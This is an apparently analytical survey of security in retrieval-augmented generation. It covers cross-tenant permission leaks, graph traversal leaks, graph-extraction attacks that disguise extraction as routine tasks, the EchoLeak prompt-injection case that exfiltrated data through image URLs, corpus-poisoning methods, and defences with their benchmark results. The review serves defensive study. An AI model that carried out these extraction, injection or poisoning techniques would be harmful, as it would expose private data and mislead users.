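D is the shared corpus, q is the query, θ is a relevance threshold, and P is the policy that decides whether user u may read document d. Basic RAG applies only the relevance test.

One experiment tested this with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage. With a check at retrieval, none did. The high rate is unsurprising, because the probes deliberately asked for forbidden documents. It shows that relevance ranking alone gives almost no protection against such requests, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions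 cause leaks.

The check also stopped all 90 prompts that tried to persuade the system to disclose private data, for example by impersonating someone with more authority. Without it, 62% to 80% of those prompts retrieved another tenant's data. The check is a much stronger guarantee than an instruction to keep secrets, because the model can't repeat a document it never received. It added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

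If the user's own software performs the check, a modified client can skip it, so Arceo and Narsing recommend running the whole search loop on the operator's server. They work at Red Hat and tested the design in OGX, an open-source framework they advocate, but their reasoning doesn't depend on OGX.

The check can also run before or after the system picks the nearest passages. A database that filters during the search returns the nearest permitted passages. A system that filters afterwards takes the nearest passages from all tenants and discards the forbidden ones, which may leave none. In a test of filtering afterwards, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five fell from 100% in a corpus of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. The share is exactly inversely proportional to the size of the corpus, which suggests an artificial test, and real documents would probably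 give a less regular pattern. But filtering afterwards does lose relevant passages, and an operator may be tempted to loosen the filter when users complain about missing results.

### Two indexes, one set of permissions

Hybrid search doubles the places where a permission check can fail. Suppose the vector index hides a salary file from engineers but the keyword index does not. The file may rank first in the keyword list, but reciprocal rank fusion scores it lower because it is absent from the vector list. It therefore often misses the top-K, so testing may not reveal the fault. The file reaches the top-K when few permitted documents match the question, which is likely when someone asks about another department's business.

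Permissions also have to be updated in both indexes together. If an employee moves to another team and the update reaches only one index, the employee can still retrieve the old team's documents through the other. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) simulated a related design, in which application code joined vectors and permissions held in separate stores. Two of 1,000 queries leaked data across tenants, compared with none when a single database enforced the permissions. The simulation deliberately included filter bugs, so the 0.2% rate reflects assumptions about how often programmers make mistakes. The paper didn't test hybrid search, but hybrid search also requires keeping two stores in sync.

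Query rewriting and re-ranking add smaller risks. Every rewritten query needs the same filter as the original. A re-ranker reads many more passages than the generator does. If another company hosts the re-ranker and the system filters passages only after re-ranking, that company receives the forbidden text.

### A four-node example

Vector-graph retrieval has a less obvious weakness because it uses vector search only to find a starting point. Suppose an engineer asks who maintains the login service, and the graph contains these four nodes.

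| Node | Contents | Who may read it | Steps from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engineering page: "Maria Chen maintains the login service" | Engineering | 0 |
| B | The entity "Maria Chen" | No label | 1 |
| C | Record of Maria Chen's salary | Human resources | 2 |
| D | Engineering rota that lists Maria Chen | Engineering | 2 |

The vector search checks permissions and returns A. The system then follows the link from A to B, the node for Maria Chen, and from B to every document that mentions her. C and D both enter the prompt, although the engineer did nothing wrong and didn't ask about salaries. The graph component can read everything, and B has no label because documents from several departments mention Chen.

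The system can check the label of each node it has collected before building the prompt, which removes C and keeps D. Refusing to follow links would also block C, but it would lose D, which the engineer is allowed to read and might need. If the check runs during the traversal and stops at any node without a matching label, the system never gets past B and also loses D. A more precise version would label B with every department that mentions her, let engineers pass through it, and apply the strict check to the documents beyond it.

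### How often the traversal crosses a boundary

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured this kind of leak in three corpora. In each, a query counted as leaking if at least one item in the retrieved context belonged to another tenant or was above the user's clearance. "Hybrid" in the title means retrieval that combines vector and graph search.

| Corpus | Vector search with permission filter | Graph added, no further check | Forbidden items per query | Graph with check on each node |
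|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 0% | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0% |
| US company filings | 0% | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0% |

The first row covers 350 ordinary questions, with no planted text. Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared entity, then to a forbidden passage, as in the example. Shared employees were the most common recognisable link. But in 52% of the leaking queries, the link was not one of the shared people, suppliers or systems that Thornton had listed. Dates and amounts of money can also become entities, so two unrelated documents may be linked because both mention 1 March. Careful handling of well-known shared names would therefore not prevent all the leaks.

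Attackers gained little by planting documents. Thornton tried four methods, each with nine to 20 planted passages. All four made every test query leak, but only about 20.5 items per query, compared with 19.4 for similar queries without planted text. The limit on how many nodes the system collects determined how much leaked. A cap of 25 nodes stopped the leaks without any permission check, presumably because the system reached the cap before it got to documents two steps away.

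The Enron figure probably overstates the harm. Thornton treated each department as a tenant and counted any email from another department as forbidden, but 92% of the emails were labeled "public", so many of the leaks may have been routine messages. The paper is also inconsistent about whether all 200 Enron queries were ordinary questions or half were adversarial. The company filings are public documents with invented restrictions, so their row shows only how often the paths exist.

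These figures all measure what reached the prompt, which the model may not repeat. In a smaller test of generated answers, a measure of contamination by leaked entities reached at most 0.32. The comparison is also between a filtered vector search and an unfiltered graph, so it shows the effect of omitting the second check, not that graphs must leak. Checking every collected node added less than a millisecond and left about 56 of the original 110 items for ordinary questions, still far more than the ten from vector search alone.

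### Summaries that mix permissions

Thornton's measure doesn't count entity nodes as leaks, because they belong to no single tenant. In GraphRAG this would miss many leaks, because the language model writes a description of each entity from all the documents that mention it. The description of Maria Chen could include her salary, and removing the salary record from the results would not remove the salary from her description.

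Community summaries have the same problem on a larger scale. If a summary draws on 19 engineering documents and one confidential personnel file, no ordinary label fits it. Labelling it "engineering" exposes whatever came from the personnel file, while labelling it "human resources" hides it from nearly everyone who needs it. The operator could build a separate graph for each group of readers, but this means repeating the extraction for each group and losing the connections between departments, which may have been the reason for building a graph.

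In one test, blocked documents got past He's source filter through the descriptions of entities and relations. The test was about trust rather than secrecy, but a confidential document would leak the same way.

### Rebuilding the graph through questions

A graph may also reveal more than any one document, such as who approves payments to whom or which patients take which drugs. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that graph designs leaked less of their source text word for word but far more of the entities and relationships in it. With the Enron emails and the Qwen-Turbo model, leakage from GraphRAG was 73.6% for entities and 74% for relationships, while basic RAG's was negligible. The graph did not increase the leakage of targeted personal details from a healthcare dataset in the same way, so the effect depends on the documents.

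An attacker can extend this to the whole graph by asking about one entity, noting its neighbours and then asking about each of them. In the four-node example, a question about the login service reveals Maria Chen, and a question about her reveals the rota and perhaps the salary record. *GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao et al., 2026) automated this and recovered 91% to 96% of the nodes from LightRAG, and 89% to 92% from a system in which an agent explores the graph step by step.

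Gu and colleagues conclude that the agent's reasoning filters out some of the structure. But the gap was at most six percentage points, and when they targeted the details of one chosen entity, the agent leaked slightly more than LightRAG with all three models they tried. They also used small pieces of a medical database and of Freebase, a general knowledge graph, to make recovery feasible. An attack on a graph with millions of nodes would need far more questions.

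A simple instruction does not stop all of these attacks. In *Graphs Don't Stay Secret*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a rule to GraphRAG's prompt that forbade it to quote retrieved data or reveal the graph's structure. Models then refused most earlier attacks, which openly ask for the data. Their own attack, GRASP, presents extraction as a routine data-processing task and changes its approach when it stops finding new relations, using at most ten queries per target.

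They tested it on 50 entities from a graph of 5,000 Enron emails and scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported relations that were real) and recall R (the share of real relations that the attack found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A relation counted only if the attack recovered both entities, the direction and the exact type.

| Model | GRASP: precision | GRASP: recall | GRASP: F1 | Best earlier attack: F1 |
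|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.8% | 67.9% | 71.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.3% |

GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the earlier attacks almost completely, but GRASP scored above 70% against both, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most exposed of the four models. Song and colleagues suggest that a more capable model carries out the disguised task more accurately. The attacker doesn't need to know entity names in advance. The team found 700 real entities with 29 exploratory questions, and attacking these entities gave an F1 of 54.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

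The attack can only extract relations that enter the prompt. About 30% of the relations stayed hidden from every attack in the test with GPT-4o-mini, mostly minor links of entities that have many links. Performance also dropped on a graph built from over 50,000 documents, to between 53% and 70% depending on the model.

Permission checks help less here than in the earlier cases because no single answer breaks a rule. The attacker may be an employee who is allowed to ask about any colleague, one at a time, but not to compile a map of the whole company. Limiting users to ten queries a minute and blocking near-identical questions hardly affected GRASP, because ten queries spread over an afternoon look like normal use. Limiting how many different entities one user can explore might work better, but it would also restrict analysts whose job is to explore.

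### Private text in an outgoing search

A system that searches the web can leak private information to the search provider as well as to its own users. Corrective RAG searches the web when the documents it retrieved look poor, and an agent may do so at any step. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo about a plan to buy a small company and then searches the web for that company's debts and lawsuits. Those searches give the provider a strong hint about the plan, even though nobody attacked the system and the user was allowed to read the memo.

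A web fallback that runs before the model has read any useful private document mostly exposes the user's question, which may itself be sensitive, for example if it names a patient. An agent's later queries can also expose the documents, because they draw on everything in its history. An operator can reduce the risk by doing the internal searches last, or by having a separate agent with no access to private files do the web research. Both options make it harder to base web searches on what the internal documents say.

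Arceo and Narsing point out that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, so a tool may return data that the user could not have opened directly. If a user loses access to a project during a session, earlier passages from it also stay in the conversation history unless the system checks permissions again at each turn.

An attacker who can plant text where the system will retrieve it may be able to leak private documents deliberately. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves from a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering that employee's question, the instructions could make it put private data in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the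 data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

A permission check at retrieval would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read both the email and the private files. The leak was possible because the system put an outsider's text and confidential text in the same prompt and had a way to send data out. Copilot sent data out through an image address, which its developers had not intended. An agent with web search is designed to send queries out, and a query containing a stolen sentence can look much like one the agent needs for its work.

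## Which defences still work when the design changes?

Researchers designed most defences against poisoning for basic RAG, where one search returns one list of passages and the generator reads them all in one prompt. Some of these defences delete suspicious passages before the generator reads them. Others change how the retriever scores passages. A third family has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A fourth finds and deletes the planted texts after a user reports a wrong answer. Each family relies on a property that basic RAG usually has but another design may not.

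### Filtering out suspicious passages

The simplest filter measures perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds a text. Attacks that use an optimiser often produce garbled wording with high perplexity, so the operator discards every document above a set threshold. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, this cut the success rate of BadRAG, a trigger-based refusal attack, from 30% to 1% on HotpotQA. But the filter cannot detect fluent falsehoods, and it did not reduce CorruptRAG-AK's success rate on Natural Questions. A filter for unusually long vectors did no better, because cosine similarity ignores length and attackers therefore have no reason to lengthen their vectors.

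Perplexity filtering should work about as well, or as badly, in every design, because the operator can run it on the documents before building any index or graph.

TrustRAG instead groups the retrieved passages by how similar their vectors are to each other and removes the groups that look planted. The idea is that several texts written to push one answer resemble each other more than ordinary passages do. The model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

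### Making the retriever harder to fool

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences that change only the retrieval step. RAGPart relies on fragments of a document usually having similar vectors to the whole. It cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every combination of k fragments.

With five fragments and k = 2, there are ten pairs. If the attacker's wording is in one fragment, it affects four of the pairs and makes up only half of the average in each. Each set of averages produces its own top-K list, and the system keeps the documents that appear in the most lists. If the system returns only one document, a planted text that tops four lists loses to a document that tops the other six. If it returns five, the planted text may still be included, because the fifth-best legitimate document may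 appear in only three lists. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of the voting method they adapted no longer holds when the system returns several documents.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than the system needs, hides a few words of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding some words lowers the similarity by at least a set amount, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the document again without them.

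Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, leave the text unchanged and test how stable its score is. ProGRank repeatedly drops random words or switches off random parts of the retriever. Each time, it calculates a gradient g, which describes how small changes to some of the retriever's parameters would change the score. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

consistency = |mean of g| / √(mean of |g|²)

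ProGRank measures how well a candidate passage's gradients agree across runs, from 0 if they cancel out to 1 if every run gives the same gradient. It lowers the scores of high-ranking candidates whose gradients disagree. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, this reduced the share of questions with a poisoned passage in the top 50 to around 30%. The paper claims only that text tuned by an optimiser is often unstable, not that all poisoned passages are.

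All three defences target documents that match the question because of a small part of their wording. In the RAGPart and RAGMask experiments, the attacker started with randomly chosen, irrelevant documents and had to make them retrievable. A false passage about OpenAI's chief executive is relevant throughout, so averaging its fragments would probably leave its score high, and RAGMask might find no single phrase to remove.

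These defences also protect only the vector search. In hybrid search, a planted text that contains a copy of the question could still be retrieved through the keyword ranking. A later re-ranker could move a text back up after ProGRank had moved it down.

### Voting and what a certificate promises

RobustRAG has the model answer the question once for each retrieved passage, without seeing the others. It then ranks the keywords in those answers and produces the final answer from the highest-ranked ones. Counting keywords instead of whole answers avoids treating "Altman" and "Sam Altman" as different answers.

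A simple vote over ten passages shows the idea. Passages that don't answer the question produce no vote.

| Passages retrieved | Correct votes | False votes | No vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 poisoned, 9 with the correct answer | 9 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 1 poisoned, 2 with the correct answer | 2 | 1 | 7 | Correct |
| 1 poisoned, 1 with the correct answer | 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| 6 poisoned, 4 with the correct answer | 4 | 6 | 0 | False |

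If all ten passages were in one prompt, a persuasive passage could change how the model interprets the other nine. CorruptRAG relies on this by inserting text that describes the competing passages as outdated. When the model answers from each passage separately and the system takes a vote, the same text can affect only the answer from its own passage.

This makes it possible to prove a limit on what an attacker can do, known as a robustness certificate. Suppose that, without an attack, the winning answer gets a votes and the runner-up gets b. An attacker who controls m of the passages can at worst turn m votes for the winner into votes for the runner-up. The winner therefore keeps its place whenever:

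a − b > 2m

If all ten passages agree, the answer survives any four poisoned passages, whatever their wording. If three passages give the answer and seven give none, it survives one poisoned passage. If only two give the answer, there is no guarantee against even one.

A certificate of this kind applies to one question and one retrieved list. It guarantees that no wording of m poisoned passages can change the result, assuming that the attacker controls at most m of the K passages and cannot influence how the model answers from the rest. It doesn't guarantee that the original answer was true or that the attacker will control no more than m passages. The proof also depends on the counting rule. In Korn's debate experiments, a language model combined the separate answers instead, and it sometimes presented the attacker's answer alongside the correct majority answer.

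ReliabilityRAG, a later defence in this family, keeps a large set of passages that do not contradict each other and favours higher-ranked ones. The preference helps only if planted texts rank low, but a text that copies the question often ranks high.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that answering from each passage separately assumes that a single passage can answer the question and that the retriever finds plenty of such passages. It also requires one model call per passage, which many operators could not afford.

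### What the benchmark found

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences on basic RAG with five retrieved passages. The table shows CorruptRAG-AK's success rate on Natural Questions, with the share of correct answers in brackets. InstructRAG makes the model explain how its answer follows from the passages and ignore unhelpful ones. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and merge this with the retrieved text.

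| Defence | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% (4%) | 50% (36%) | 20% (74%) |
| Perplexity filter | 89% (4%) | 47% (37%) | 23% (72%) |
| AstuteRAG | 69% (23%) | 31% (70%) | 16% (83%) |
| InstructRAG | 62% (37%) | 29% (71%) | 13% (82%) |
| RobustRAG | 26% (46%) | 8% (72%) | 7% (79%) |
| TrustRAG | 4% (70%) | 5% (71%) | 6% (71%) |

Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly on the original corpus and 98% on the other two.

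Adding 30 correct passages per question to the corpus hardly changed TrustRAG's accuracy, although TrustRAG looked clearly better than the other defences on the original corpus. This is probably because TrustRAG often deleted everything the retriever had found, leaving GPT-4o-mini to answer from its own knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, TrustRAG often removed all five passages even when all were harmless. On the densest corpus, the system gave slightly more correct answers with no defence than with TrustRAG. The gap was wider under black-box PoisonedRAG, where the system answered 89% of questions correctly with no defence and 73% with TrustRAG.

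The benchmark's false-positive rates show the same problem. On the densest corpus, TrustRAG's rate under CorruptRAG-AK was 91%. The definition is the share of harmless texts that the defence wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

"All harmless texts" evidently means those among the five retrieved, not all 2.7 million Wikipedia texts in the corpus. In one test, a filter that flagged nothing scored 4% for detection accuracy, which matches the share of harmless passages among those retrieved. It would have scored over 99.9% across the whole corpus. TrustRAG therefore discarded 91% of the legitimate retrieved passages that the generator should have read.

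TrustRAG's false-positive rate on the original corpus was only 4%, but this figure means little because planted texts filled almost every slot. The questions used for the Phantom attack are a better test because the system retrieved none of Phantom's texts under cosine similarity. On those questions, it discarded 26% of the harmless passages from the original Natural Questions corpus and 50% from MS-MARCO. With 30 correct passages added to Natural Questions, it discarded all of them.

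The added passages probably made this worse because they all began with the question, so they resembled each other much like planted texts do. Real corpora can also contain groups of similar texts, such as copies of one news report or successive versions of a company policy.

RobustRAG's 26% on the original corpus also can't be credited to voting, because planted texts filled about 4.8 of the five slots and should have won almost any vote. One possible explanation is that the model no longer sees the planted texts when it writes the final answer, so its own knowledge has more influence. CorruptRAG's texts also mention the correct answer to dismiss it, which may keep that answer among the keywords. The corpus with five added passages is a fairer test, because planted texts filled only about two slots. RobustRAG cut the attack's success there from 50% to 8% and doubled the share of correct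 answers.

RobustRAG can also cause refusals by itself. On the Phantom questions with the original corpus, it raised refusals from 0% to 14% and lowered accuracy from 99% to 84%. JamInject's planted instructions to refuse still succeeded on 53% of questions under RobustRAG, compared with 7% under InstructRAG and 8% under AstuteRAG.

What the model learned in training can provide similar protection without a filter. FLARE, a design that searches only when the model has low confidence in its first answer, reduced CorruptRAG-AK's success to 12% on the original corpus and answered 64% of questions correctly. With 30 correct passages added, its accuracy rose only to 75%. FLARE and TrustRAG both do well when the model can answer correctly without retrieval, so they would be much less useful for a company's internal documents, which were not in the model's training data.

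### When the passages are no longer separate

Zhang and colleagues tested the defences only on basic RAG and tested the more elaborate designs without them. The combinations below are untested in these papers, so the predictions about them are based on how each defence works.

Voting works poorly for questions that need several passages. Suppose a user asks where the head of OpenAI was born, and the system retrieves ten passages. One says that Sam Altman leads OpenAI, and another says that Altman was born in Chicago. A model that reads either passage alone cannot answer. If a third passage, planted by an attacker, says that the head of OpenAI was born in Leeds, the false answer wins by one vote to none, even though the other nine passages are legitimate. The certificate is still valid, but it guarantees nothing here because there were no correct votes.

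The benchmark doesn't show this drawback clearly. On the Phantom questions, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on HotpotQA, which is meant to require several passages, and by 15 on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini may have answered many of the HotpotQA questions from its training data, or combined keywords from different passages in the final step. Questions about invented facts would give a better test, because no model could answer them from its training data.

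In GraphRAG, a retrieved passage no longer corresponds to a single source document. A community summary may draw on 20 documents, one of them planted, and the same planted document may also affect several entity descriptions. If each summary or description gets one vote, one planted document can influence many votes, so limiting the number of poisoned documents no longer limits the number of poisoned votes to the same degree. An operator could build separate graphs from separate groups of documents and take a majority vote across their answers, but would lose the connections between documents in different groups.

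Retriever-based defences have a related problem in GraphRAG. RAGMask, for example, looks for wording that the attacker added to get a document retrieved. But the language model that builds the graph writes new descriptions, which may keep the false claim without that wording. RAGMask would then have nothing unusual to remove.

### When the search continues

An agent's searches also change which passages the defence must judge. A certificate is based on a fixed set of legitimate passages, but a planted text retrieved in the first search can change the next query and replace them all. In KidnapRAG, the agent searches for an invented name, so every relevant result may belong to the attacker, in which case the vote would be unanimous but wrong. TrustRAG might do better if it removed the whole group of planted passages, but the agent would still have wasted a search and might search for the same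 name again.

Small error rates also accumulate over repeated searches. TrustRAG missed 5% of CorruptRAG-AK's retrieved texts on the densest corpus. If an agent ran five searches that each returned one new planted text, and the misses were independent, at least one text would get through 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The defence can also delete harmless passages on each search, which matters more in a loop because an agent that loses its evidence may keep searching.

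A malicious retriever is harder for RAGPart, RAGMask and ProGRank to defend against, because they rely on its vectors or scores. A hidden rule that favours one document could also favour its fragments. ProGRank can run its stability test on a substitute retriever, an option meant for operators who cannot inspect the real one. A trustworthy substitute might reveal that a promoted document is unstable or irrelevant, but it could not restore evidence that the malicious retriever never returned.

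### A false claim in five pieces

Many of these defences judge passages one at a time. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) describes an attack that spreads a false claim across five documents. Each is a paragraph of about 120 words, and only 19 to 29 of those words support the claim. One document emphasises details that make the false answer seem plausible, another connects the question to related ideas, and a third blurs the difference between the true and false answers. The fourth treats the false answer as background knowledge, and the fifth states it briefly.

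The team tested 108 configurations of basic and graph-based retrieval and used regression to estimate the effect of each choice. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points, because more of the pieces could appear together. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered the rate by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy as well raised it by 11 points. The graph-based retriever lowered the rate by 6.4 points. Pereira and colleagues found that graph and vector retrieval gave less protection against this attack than against more direct poisoning.

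The evidence that the documents are hard to detect is weaker. The team scored them with its own measure, which gives a sentence 45 out of 100 points for stating the false claim, so an attack that mostly avoids stating the claim will score low even if another detector would catch it.

The paper did not test TrustRAG, RobustRAG or the other defences in this section. A perplexity filter would probably miss the documents because they are fluent. Voting might work well because the model never reads the pieces together. A model that reads a vague paragraph alone may give no answer, leaving the attacker with only one or two votes. Reading the pieces separately also makes multi-step questions harder to answer, and an operator who turns voting off to answer them would make this attack possible again.

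### Removing poison after a wrong answer

The remaining family accepts that some attacks will succeed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduce RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It works as follows:

1. The system repeats the search for the user's question and retrieves the top K texts.
2. A language model reads each text separately and decides whether it led to the reported answer.
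3. The system removes the flagged texts and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found K texts that the model considers harmless.

If five planted texts fill the top five, the first round removes them and the second reaches the legitimate passages they had displaced. The method needs no access to the internals of the retriever or the generator. Operators can also use it to find out which source the planted texts came through. The team reports that it worked against three attacks on three datasets and withstood two adaptive attacks.

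Its main limitation is that someone has to notice the error first. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject may never notice it, and an agent may act on the answer before anyone reads it. False reports are another risk. The model has to ignore its background knowledge when it judges a text, because it might otherwise refuse to assess false claims. If an attacker reported "Sam Altman" as a wrong answer, the model might flag every passage that correctly names him. An operator should verify a report before deleting anything.

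Other designs also make it harder to trace poisoned text. An agent may have found the text through its fourth query, so repeating the user's question would not retrieve it. The operator would need to record every query and repeat the tracing for each one. If a claim is split across five texts, each might look harmless when the model reads it alone.

Deleting a poisoned document may not remove its false claim from the system. In GraphRAG, the claim can remain in entity descriptions and community summaries until the operator rebuilds them. An agent with stored memory may also have saved the claim as a fact, with no link to its source.

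## What happens when several of these designs are combined in one system?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one component at a time, but real systems often chain several. A company's assistant might cut documents into chunks, run a hybrid search, re-rank the results and let an agent decide whether to search again. A planted text has to get through every stage to affect the answer, so adding stages can make an attack harder, but some stages also help attackers. A language-model re-ranker may follow an instruction in a passage and rank that passage higher, and a system that falls back on web search can retrieve text from anyone who can publish a page.

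### When pass rates can be multiplied

Suppose the retriever returns 60% of an attacker's planted texts, the re-ranker passes on 50%, and the generator gives the false answer for 40%. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 gives an overall success rate of 12%. This is right only if each rate is conditional, meaning that it counts only texts that passed the stage before:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(in the top-K, if retrieved) × P(false answer, if in the top-K)

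Out of 100 texts, the retriever would return 60, the re-ranker would keep 30 of those, and 12 of the 30 would produce the false answer.

If researchers instead test each stage separately on all 100 texts and get the same three rates, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It depends on whether the same texts pass every test, as they mostly do in this invented example.

| Kind of planted text | Number | Retriever | Re-ranker | Generator |
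|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the question and plainly states the false answer | 40 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Garbled, tuned to the embedding model | 20 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Relevant but vague, worded unlike the question | 10 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Off the subject | 30 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Total that pass | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Multiplying the totals still gives 12%, but 40 of the texts succeed. An attacker who understood this would write only the first kind, and every text would succeed. The stages aren't independent barriers because they all favour passages that resemble the question and answer it directly.

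### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

*Can It Reach the Generator?* follows seven attacks through the retrieval, re-ranking and generation stages of a shopping assistant. The attacker edits a product's description so that the assistant will recommend it. The retriever selects ten products from Amazon search data, Qwen3-8B re-ranks them and passes on five, and the same model recommends three of those. For each query, the researchers edited the product that the re-ranker had originally placed tenth, which would not have reached the generator without the edit.

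The table averages the results for keyword and vector search. Each figure is a share of all edited products, so multiplying the figures in a row would count the same losses twice. For the last column, the researchers skipped retrieval and put the edited product straight into the re-ranker's input.

| Attack | Retrieved | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
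| CORE-reason | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| CORE-review | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| TAP | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Criteria hijacking | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| Rank Anything First | 77% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| StealthRank | 77% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Older token-based attack | 71% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Criteria hijacking, which redefines "relevant" for the re-ranker, lost most of its effect. It adds the same instruction, unrelated to the query, to every description, so 41% of the edited products dropped out of the retriever's top ten. In the first three attacks, a language model writes the added text and improves it over several attempts. This text can stay on topic, so it survives retrieval much better.

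If retrieval were independent of the later stages, multiplying their success rates would give the overall rate. For criteria hijacking, that would be about 26% (59% of 44%), but the measured rate was only 15%. For CORE-reason, it would be about 47%, but the measured rate was 54%. CORE-reason's added text repeats the user's query several times, which the retriever ranks higher, so the attack succeeded more often in the full pipeline than when the researchers skipped retrieval.

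Part of the shortfall for criteria hijacking may come from the order of the re-ranker's input. When the researchers skipped retrieval, they always put the edited product tenth. Moving a product from sixth to tenth place in the input raised this attack's chance of reaching the re-ranker's top three by about 35 percentage points. The generator instead favoured products near the start of its input. This combination could help an attacker, because the re-ranker may move a text from the bottom of the list to the top, where it has more influence on the generator.

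In a related test without the first search, adding the re-ranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, and passing on only the top five products lowered it by 4.6 points. The extra stage therefore helped the attackers overall, at least with a model that the researchers chose partly because it was easy to attack.

The paper concludes that earlier studies substantially overstated the threat by skipping retrieval and re-ranking, but its evidence is mixed. For products that started in tenth place, average success was 23% in the full pipeline and 30% with retrieval skipped. For products that started sixth, it was 33% either way. The last three attacks in the table succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time even when the researchers gave the ten products directly to the generator, so the full pipeline doesn't explain much of their failure. All the results come from one model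 and one shopping dataset, and getting a product recommended may be easier than changing a factual answer.

A system could also add a detector as a further stage. Three ready-made detectors missed nearly all of the texts from both CORE attacks. The researchers trained another detector on examples of the same seven attacks, and it caught most of them, though the attackers did not try to evade it. When one document in ten was an attack, about 29% of the documents this detector flagged were harmless.

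### Long documents and reworded questions

A planted text can also fail before the first search, because chunking may split it. *Confundo* describes tests of this using questions about the Harry Potter books. The system split documents into chunks of 128 tokens and put the top three chunks in the prompt. The attacker hid one short text per question in a longer document. AuthChain, the most successful of four earlier attacks, worked 54% of the time with Llama-3-8B as the generator. Rewording the questions cut the earlier attacks' success by a further 40% to 50%.

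Rewording had far less effect in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where PoisonedRAG's success rate stayed at 62%. Their attacker planted five texts in a corpus with little competition, so the texts still filled most of the retrieval slots when they matched the query slightly less well. A single text in a longer document is more likely to lose its slot.

The Confundo attacker prepares for these problems by training a small language model to write the planted texts. The model earns a higher reward when stand-in retrievers rank its text well and a stand-in generator repeats the false answer. The text also has to work for paraphrases of the question. The training process cuts each text at a random point and rewards the model if at least one of the two pieces still works. The attacker never sees or queries the target system.

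The Confundo attack succeeded 88% of the time with one poisoned text per question, and rewording the questions reduced its success by only 7%. Its texts were nearly always retrieved, even by retrievers not used in its training, including a hybrid one. With a re-ranker, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time. Paraphrasing both the question and the retrieved chunks lowered its success rate to 73% with Llama-3-8B, but only to 83% with Qwen3-8B.

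The researchers also trained a version without the paraphrases and random cuts. The target system still retrieved this version's texts for 91% of questions, compared with 100% for the full version, but success with Llama-3-8B fell from 88% to 59%. Most of the loss therefore came after retrieval, and a test that measured only retrieval would have missed most of it. A likely reason for the loss is that the system sometimes retrieved a chunk that resembled the question but no longer contained the whole false claim.

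An attacker also doesn't have to retrain the model for every target. A model trained on the Harry Potter questions succeeded on 78% of questions from a news dataset that was not in its training data. The comparison with earlier attacks still needs independent confirmation, because Confundo's developers ran all the attacks in a setup they had designed Confundo to handle.

### One attack against three defences

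*SilentRetrieval* measured how defences combine, using an attack that plants one passage per question. The attacker, who can inspect the retriever, takes the passage that ranks first for the question, changes some of its words, and adds a sentence with the false answer. As with criteria hijacking, text written for the generator can fail at the retriever. Here, the added sentence can ruin the passage's match with the question. With the word changes, 85% of the planted passages still reached the top ten, compared with 38% without them.

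The tests ran queries from Natural Questions against a corpus of 361,000 passages, with Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly weak model, as the generator. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. Passage isolation is a voting defence modelled on RobustRAG. In the adapted attack, the attacker also tuned the text to the defender's re-ranker and, where the system used hybrid search, to its keywords.

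| Defence | Planted passage in top five | Attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 57.5% | Not applicable |
| Hybrid search | 68% | 52.3% | Not tested |
| Re-ranker | 62% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid search and re-ranker | 55% | 41.5% | 44.1% |
| Passage isolation | 77% | 38.2% | Not tested |
| All three | 55% | 25.6% | Not tested |

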